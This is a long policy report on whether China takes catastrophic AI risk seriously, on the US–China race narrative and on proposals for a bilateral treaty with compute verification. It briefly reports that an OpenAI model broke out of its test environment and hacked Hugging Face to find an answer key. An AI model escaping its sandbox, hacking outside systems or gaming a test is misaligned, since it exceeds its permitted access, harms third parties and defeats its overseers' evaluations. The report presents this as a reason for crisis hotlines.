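Some Chinese scientists have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The central government backed the conference, so the authorities evidently tolerate such warnings from a scientist of his standing. Scientists can also influence policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that intellectuals help to shape it.

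The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is these scientists' most visible achievement. Singer and colleagues trace it to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models. Seven months later, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark brought up a Chinese counterpart. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and the winners presented CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

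The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the cabinet adviser Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. At its launch, it called for international red lines and for warnings about AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's AI safety institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's leaders are genuinely worried, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a seat in international discussions.

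They suggested treating the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was mixed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety. It also reports that the organisers released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

### Companies and money

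Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of a government ministry. Anthropic's count suggests that far fewer had published any safety evaluations by 2025. A state research institute runs safety assessments and invites companies to register for them, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

Chinese AI companies showed signs of doing more on safety in 2026. The briefings listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's efforts to curb hacking with Kimi. But in May, Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

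One explanation, from Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted by Thompson, is that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American work on alignment and security. If the government thinks the same way, it could take the danger seriously and still spend very little on reducing it. By contrast, it has invested huge sums in chips, where it wants a capability of its own.

### How sincere the concern is

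Sheehan and his colleagues at Carnegie think the leaders' concern is real and growing, though it still ranks below economic growth. Although the foreign ministry responded angrily to Dario Amodei's September essay, Sheehan and Zhuang found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (November 2026) that Chinese technologists and policy experts were mostly sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Some influential policy experts told them they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response.

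This reading is more plausible because the party has a selfish reason to worry. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control, and the party is unusually sensitive about losing control. Beijing was also not just copying Washington, because the Politburo's session and the second framework both came after the Trump administration turned away from AI safety in January 2025. A sceptic could answer that America's retreat gave China a chance to lead the international discussion, but that would explain the speeches better than it explains the guidance for Chinese regulators.

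Lao Mein (2023), an early sceptic writing from inside China, dismissed a new Chinese AI guideline as "a PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing, in a LessWrong post titled *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. Western optimists had taken the guideline as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. Lao Mein replied that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons, and that Chinese scientists know which phrases please Western journals. Lao Mein counted one group in China doing technical alignment work, funded entirely by its founder, and predicted that without a change of course there would still be no real field in five years.

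Commenters complained that the post contained almost no evidence. One who had done business in China thought its leaders, many of them engineers, would be more open to a technical argument about risk than Western politicians would be. Another had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that got more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

A year later, the prediction about the field looked wrong. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. It used a broader definition than Lao Mein's, but the difference is too large for the definition alone to explain. The claim about treaties has held up better, since publishing more papers does not make a government willing to limit itself.

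Other sceptics accept that the party cares about safety but dislike how it defines safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risk but warns that the party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies. It considers parts of the official idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Some policymakers in Washington also fear that technical cooperation would help China build more dangerous systems. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's members, on a trade blacklist.

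Sheehan suggests that when Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", American negotiators could judge their sincerity by asking how they test for it. The detail in the answers would show whether anybody had thought about the problem. He acknowledges that this test is better at revealing what officials understand than what they intend. He would walk away if the Chinese offered more safety in exchange for chips, since half-hearted safety work done as a concession would not succeed. That position also rules out an offer that some critics of export controls want Washington to make, which ties chips to international limits.

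Decisions that sacrificed something for safety would be stronger evidence that China's leaders are concerned. If regulators held back a profitable model because it had resisted shutdown in a test, or gave CnAISDA the staff and authority to inspect DeepSeek, it would be hard to argue that only scientists cared. The instrumental reading would gain support if warnings about loss of control stayed in English-language speeches but disappeared from Chinese standards. If the warnings kept appearing in standards but never became binding requirements, the likeliest explanation would be that the worried experts can write documents but cannot overrule the ministries that want growth.

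Official concern could also rise and fall. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's leaders shift the balance between control and growth depending on how they see the country's technological and economic position. In 2023, for example, leaders softened the draft rules on generative AI when they wanted to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. If they put growth first when they think China is behind, the hawks' strategy of keeping it behind may also make them less careful.

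### Whether China is racing to AGI

A government can fear AGI and still try to build it, as American labs do, so whether China is racing to build AGI has to be judged on separate evidence.

China's main recent AI policy is called AI+, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a tool for improving a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. He added that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care most about, so the two countries differ more in aim than in effort. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints have led Chinese developers to compete in ways other than racing to AGI. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, expects the contest to last a decade and to be decided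 by whose technology developing countries use and whose industries benefit most. She thinks this explains why Beijing is willing to slow the release of models and refuse Nvidia's chips, neither of which makes much sense in a short race.

There is also no public sign of a state project to concentrate computing power, which Garrison Lovely proposed as a test. It is a good test because China has too few chips to divide among competing labs and still match the largest American training runs.

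The companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek and Moonshot say AGI is their goal, according to Chorzempa, who considers himself an outlier in how seriously he takes such statements. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came across as devoted to building AGI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), has also discussed AGI in public, emphasizing safety testing and responsible use. Some labs have told investors they hope to get AI to improve itself, and Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could manage its own improvement.

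Brakel noted in 2024 that Zhu Songchun ran a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and that he and the science minister, Yin Hejun, were leading opponents of restraint.

Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly rewrites itself. Qian points out that each country expects the kind of AGI it is best equipped to build, since China has factories and the United States has chips. If she is right, each could miss signs of the other's progress. Officials in Washington might see a huge Chinese robotics programme as ordinary industrial policy, even if the people running it saw it as the route to AGI.

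China's leading companies appear to want AGI, while its government appears to want useful AI everywhere and not to have bet yet on a sudden leap in capabilities. This is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because the government could now choose from several capable labs if it decided to race. In July 2026, Trivium China described the state as weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against concerns about cybersecurity and whether anyone can control the models.

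### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions on exporting 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to begin registering certain transfers immediately.

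The thresholds appear in Rong Zhihui (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang whose title roughly means "No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world". The core technology of a large model needs permission if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten

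The draft would also restrict AI agents that pass certain limits, such as software that coordinates 60 or more agents at once. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

The draft has wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the draft does not cover technology already public. Kimi K3 exceeds the limit on parameters, but its open-weight version is exempt, as is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit and would not be exempt, because Baidu has not released its weights.

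AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. The ban on malware technology fits that explanation. The rules for large models fit it badly, since a terrorist could download K3 while a foreign company would need permission to install ERNIE on its own computers. The top-ten condition is also an odd measure of danger, because a model would drop out of the ranking as soon as rivals released better ones, without becoming any safer.

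Rong's simpler explanation is that the Manus case pushed the government towards export rules that protect its "technological sovereignty". Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft therefore shows that China's leaders consider advanced AI a strategic asset and worry about AI-assisted hacking, but it reveals little about whether they fear losing control of AI.

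China may yet restrict access to its own AI models, which would be more telling. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that the government may introduce stricter rules for riskier open-weight models. China gains influence abroad by giving its models away, so holding back a dangerous one would be a real sacrifice, provided that the rules also applied at home.

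### Why the evidence is hard to read

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing a catastrophe, stopping hackers or keeping chatbots from criticising the party, and a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

Official translations can also change the emphasis. CnAISDA puts "safety" before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese one. In the English text of its launch statement, CnAISDA asks governments and scientists to set "early warning thresholds" for dangerous AI systems, but in the Chinese text it asks only for early warning. The difference matters because somebody could later accuse China of crossing a threshold.

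Censorship makes silence and agreement equally hard to interpret. Chinese universities generally have party officials as presidents, and Lao Mein wrote that people face much worse consequences for weird ideas in China than in the West. A scientist who fears extinction may keep quiet, and one who doesn't may repeat Xi's phrase about human control because it is the official line. A leaked transcript of Liang talking to investors is therefore better evidence of belief than most of what Chinese executives say on stage.

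Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people who take part in the exchanges they describe. Singer organises dialogues between American and Chinese experts, Concordia AI hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, and Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads. They know far more than most outsiders, but they mainly meet Chinese experts who are willing to discuss AI safety with foreigners. Xiao acknowledges an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because much of the knowledge of frontier risks is in companies and universities, while the power to act on it is in government.

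Specialists are cautious about claiming to know what China's leaders think even about more familiar AI risks, such as unemployment. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds fears of unemployment in policy documents, state media and ordinary conversation, but he qualifies his claim that these fears have reached senior party officials with "as best as we can tell".

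## The race narrative as a lobbying tool and a self-fulfilling prophecy

Specialists hesitate to say what China's leaders think about AI, but some American technology companies have told Washington since 2017 that China is racing to beat the United States. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the companies' claim through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and examines what its promoters wanted from the government. Such a history can show who used the argument and what they asked for, but not whether it changed anyone's vote.

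Lu described the findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

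Over the years, the companies used much the same warning about China to support different requests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, who had courted the Chinese government two years earlier, told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, America would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Palantir and Scale AI then used the Chinese threat to argue for a bigger military AI budget, and won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

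### What the companies wanted

OpenAI made one of the earliest pitches. Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker article that Transformer cites. One official, who was unusually well placed to check the claim, later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

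In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the race with China to lobby against a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, the first such requirement in the United States. The firm paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, so it is unclear how much the warning about China mattered. California later passed a less strict law, SB 53.

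On the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Six weeks later, Wang co-authored the strategy paper that proposed MAIM and warned against an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. He may have seen the two as consistent, since the paper also recommends that the United States compete in chips and military AI, but the advertisement gave no hint of the paper's warning.

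In March 2025 OpenAI sent the administration its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes its warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Data centres bear directly on a contest over computing power, but the copyright request has a weaker connection to national security and would clearly benefit OpenAI.

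Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman entered electoral politics that August with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to back politicians friendly to the AI industry and to fight policies that, in its view, would let China overtake America in AI.

Companies have used the race narrative well beyond AI safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found them using it against antitrust and privacy rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a common theme, citing an IBM executive who asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. More recently, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, blamed Beijing for Americans'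 opposition to data centres. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, said Chinese state media was more likely "riding that wave" than causing the opposition.

### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that either an actual race or the rhetoric of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A year later, an article publicised by the Center for a New American Security argued that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems (CNAS, 2019).

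In a passage from his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. He mainly attacks what he calls the narrative's "stronger forms", in which the winner gains lasting dominance.

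The fiction could come true in four steps:

1. Influential Americans say that China is racing and that the winner will dominate the world.
2. Washington acts on this by withholding chips and loosening rules at home.
3. Chinese leaders infer that the United States wants to dominate them and might soon be able to.
4. They start a crash programme of their own, which the Americans then cite as proof that they were right.

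The self-fulfilling prophecy is a security dilemma that begins with a mistaken belief that a race is under way. The rhetoric creates the race only if China would otherwise have stayed out of it. If Aschenbrenner is right that Beijing will join once it sees what AI can do, the rhetoric only makes the race start sooner.

Plenty of evidence shows that race rhetoric and policy go together. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and it calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, much as the companies had asked. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, before the companies sent in their suggestions, so he may not have needed persuading. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* described American race talk as more of a "rationalization of policy",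 added after the fact.

The US government has also ignored the race rhetoric when convenient. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government consistently trying to win would not have loosened its export controls on the H200. It presumably would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after launch either, as the Economic Security Project says the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Biden's officials invoked the race to justify keeping chips from China, while Trump's invoke it to justify selling them, so the race narrative probably doesn't determine which policy an administration chooses.

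The evidence about what Chinese people infer is thinner. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that the language of a race is deepening mistrust between the two countries. Both accounts are first-hand, but they come from people who already favour cooperation, and neither shows what the Politburo concluded. Chinese leaders can also judge American intentions from the chip ban, which would have looked hostile whatever Americans called it.

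China has responded to American restrictions by spending heavily on its own chip industry, turning away Nvidia's products and drafting export controls on AI technology. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which the restrictions lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. However, China was investing in chips long before the restrictions, so they can explain only part of its response.

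China has not responded with a crash programme for AGI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. Chan told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The prophecy has therefore come partly true for chips but not, as far as outsiders can tell, for AGI. This is uncomfortable for safety-minded hawks, because the policy they support most is the one that has most clearly affected Beijing.

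### The missile gap

The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them, a fear that Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares with today's. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing a "missile gap". Satellite photographs soon showed that America was ahead, but his administration went on to build about 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness, and by the end of the decade it had roughly caught up in land-based long-range missiles.

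Rendall and colleagues see a general pattern in which groups that have privileged information and stand to gain from competition exaggerate a foreign threat. The missile gap fits this pattern fairly well, since a bigger missile programme would have benefited air force officials and arms makers. It also shows that a country can keep building weapons after learning that the threat was exaggerated.

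Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears of a missile gap by boasting about his missiles, whereas Xi Jinping has not claimed to be close to superintelligence. A mistaken belief that China intends to build AGI could also last much longer than the belief in the missile gap did, because satellites could count missiles but can't detect intentions.

### Interested parties can be right

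Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can accept his whole history and still think the race is real. Lu grants that some promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns. Some of the best evidence of sincerity comes from private conversations, where speakers have less reason to put on a show. Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior advisers on background wrote that these conversations always came back to China, and that the advisers were "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to beat it. People outside the companies also see a race, including the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), who describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

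Sincerity and self-interest often go together. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He could have made those investments because he believed his own forecast. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument, but it isn't evidence of any particular flaw in it.

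Motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check a claim about chip production, whoever makes it, but Altman's 2017 story about a secret Chinese project relied on the suggestion that he knew something others didn't. One useful test of a company's motives is whether it supports measures against China that would cost it money. Nvidia does badly on this test, because it talks of America winning but wants to sell chips to China. The test is not very informative for Anthropic, because the chip controls it supports also hold back its competitors.

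Competition in chips and models is real. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute paper that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint on their ambitions. Critics of the race narrative mostly accept this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real and the risks genuine, but questions whether the first to reach AGI would stay ahead for good. Companies gain from blurring the difference between ordinary commercial rivalry, which would justify weighing the drawbacks of a safety rule, and a race for permanent dominance, which seems to justify having no rule at all.

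### Whether safety rules would lose the race

In a 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested the companies' argument by assuming that the race was real and asking how much safety rules would slow America down. The bills he considered would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

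He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, and estimated their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed similar work would cost a large company $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of a training run costing at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for likely future rules such as outside audits. The combined 2% would reduce a 10-to-1 American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 to 1.

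Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If every further tenfold increase is worth the same, his figures can be turned into time:

| Change | US advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 10 → 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% to costs | 10 → 9.1 | 15–30 days |
| Chip smuggling continues | 31 → 10 | 6–12 months |
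| US allows large chip sales | 10 → 1.7 | 9–18 months |

The last two rows use projections of what each country would add in 2026, so the full effect would take time to build up, and sales have not reached the projected scale. But the differences are so large that even if the safety rules cost ten times what Alexander expected, they would still matter far less than smuggling.

Newer production figures favour the United States even more. Feith cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. That is an advantage of at least 43 to one, though the comparison leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

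Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected his conclusion. He thinks money is the wrong measure, because rules slow down everyone who has to work around them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he says they slow the business by far more than 2.5%, though he adds that Facebook must think the lawyers are worth it. He also expects rules to accumulate once a government starts making them, as they did in finance after 2008.

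Alexander tried to include delay in his 1%, but a percentage of training costs is a poor measure of it. If a test delays a model by a month, the lead shrinks by a month however many chips the developer owns. The best Chinese open-weight models trailed by about four months in early 2026, so a month would be a quarter of the lead.

Krishnan's objection is strongest against rules that make developers wait for permission, such as Amodei's later proposal for a power to block dangerous models. The bills Alexander discussed mostly required companies to disclose and report, and developers can run many tests while they finish a model. A delay before public release would also hold back any Chinese company that distills American models, because it needs access to a model to distill it.

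Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about whether safety rules might help America. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their model weights, which could make the weights harder to steal. He adds that tracking chips for safety reasons would also expose smugglers. Krishnan replies that better security preserves the lead only if China's progress depends on theft, and he saw little sign of that. The American agencies' later accusations of distillation suggest that copying matters more than he thought. But securing the weights would not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

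Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and moving faster without them makes a country safer. Against the first condition, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a government gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it. A hawk could answer that a small lead makes every month more valuable. That is true if the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently, but much less so if AI is an ordinary industry in which a rival can catch up. Lawfare published a version of the second view, arguing that the marginal benefits of American superiority don't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get.

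Krishnan also warns that China's lack of interest in superintelligence could change quickly, given the Communist Party's record of redirecting money to whatever it considers strategic. Alexander's calculation depends on that lack of interest, because he assumes China is content to stay a year or two behind and compete on applications. The companies that talk most about a race could therefore undermine his calculation more than any safety bill would, by persuading Beijing to try to take the lead.

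Alexander's figures do not cover a pause. Most supporters of a pause want China to join it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, argues that such a deal would favour Beijing even if it covered both countries equally. It says courts would make American companies largely comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not.

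## Proposals for an agreement between the United States and China

Whether a pause would favour Beijing depends on its terms and on whether foreigners could check that Chinese companies were complying. Proposals from people outside government range from hotlines between officials to a treaty that would let its members bomb a data centre.

### Hotlines, shared research and red lines

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) make the mildest proposal. They expect China to build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, so they want the United States to keep competing while it works with China on dangers that threaten both. American leaders would start by assuring Beijing that they do not intend to undermine its rule, which Amodei's entente might do. The two countries would then develop guardrails against catastrophic failures. The United States would share safety lessons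 where appropriate and pay to fix security flaws in open-source software.

Firmer commitments would need checking, probably by tracking computing power. Brundage and Werner suggest drawing on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their plan doesn't limit what either country may build, so a government that refused to take part would lose little.

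*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, describes similar first steps towards a much stricter treaty. Officials would set up secure lines to each other, exchange confidential lists of their most powerful AI systems every year, and give notice before large training runs. They could also use these lines to report accidents. An OpenAI model has already broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

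Red lines would go further and rule out certain AI systems. Chinese and Western scientists have proposed some at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Amadori and colleagues quote one from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists offered their list to help countries coordinate, but they cannot bind their governments or punish a country that ignores the red lines.

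The weapons line would also be hard to apply in time, because a developer might not learn that a model had crossed it until after training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred their treaty to limit capabilities, but they settled for limiting computation because people can measure it in advance.

### Plan A

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario about how things could go well. It describes a deal called Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

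Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. The United States and China would ban intelligence explosions and cap AI capabilities, raising the cap at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would hold the cap at about the level of the best human experts, then set huge numbers of AI systems at that level to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, which would help rivals catch up and let outsiders spot dangerous methods.

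Each government would regulate its own companies. Other countries would join later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists what they would get in return: data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the scenario.)

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Kokotajlo said that if the deal collapsed, the two countries might by then have 10 or 100 times as many chips as when they signed it. A new race would therefore go even faster than the one they had stopped. He wants each country to be able to destroy the chips its rival has added since the deal. They could install kill switches, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without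 bloodshed.

If the negotiations failed, the United States would fall back on plans familiar to hawks. It could use a few months of its lead to work on safety, or do so while also sabotaging Chinese AI. In the scenario's versions of these plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. This usefully challenges the usual assumption that China would be the one to refuse inspections.

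Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. The planners give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 27 times. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The draft would also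 ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, each with a veto, and would try to bring in every other country. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

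Owners would not have to declare a cluster of 16 H100s or fewer. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 760. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. The largest undeclared cluster would therefore manage

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

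Dividing 10^24 by this figure gives about 63 million seconds, or two years. Larger clusters would take proportionally less time.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
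| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

Under the timetable in the last column, governments would register most clusters shortly before the clusters could reach the banned amount of training. This doesn't match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. The limit on further training of existing models is also easier to break in secret, because sixteen H100s could train an open-weight model for another 10^23 operations in 73 days.

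### How inspectors would check

The first task is to find the chips that already exist. Sales records from Nvidia and other suppliers show who bought them, and governments would require owners to report their chips. Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, whose chips alone would draw seven megawatts. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because the sales records don't show where they went.

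New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to the data centre. A precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories and X-ray some of them.

Owners would keep their chips but would have to house large clusters in declared data centres. Inspectors could use cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic, though these reveal only roughly what the chips are doing. To learn more, inspectors would ask the operator to declare every workload, and would rerun some to see whether the results matched. They could also hinder training by slowing the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

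Tamper-resistant monitors in the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect developing good monitors to take two to five years, while Plan A expects its monitoring equipment to be ready in one or two. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, a small fraction of what the largest American cloud companies invest in a year.

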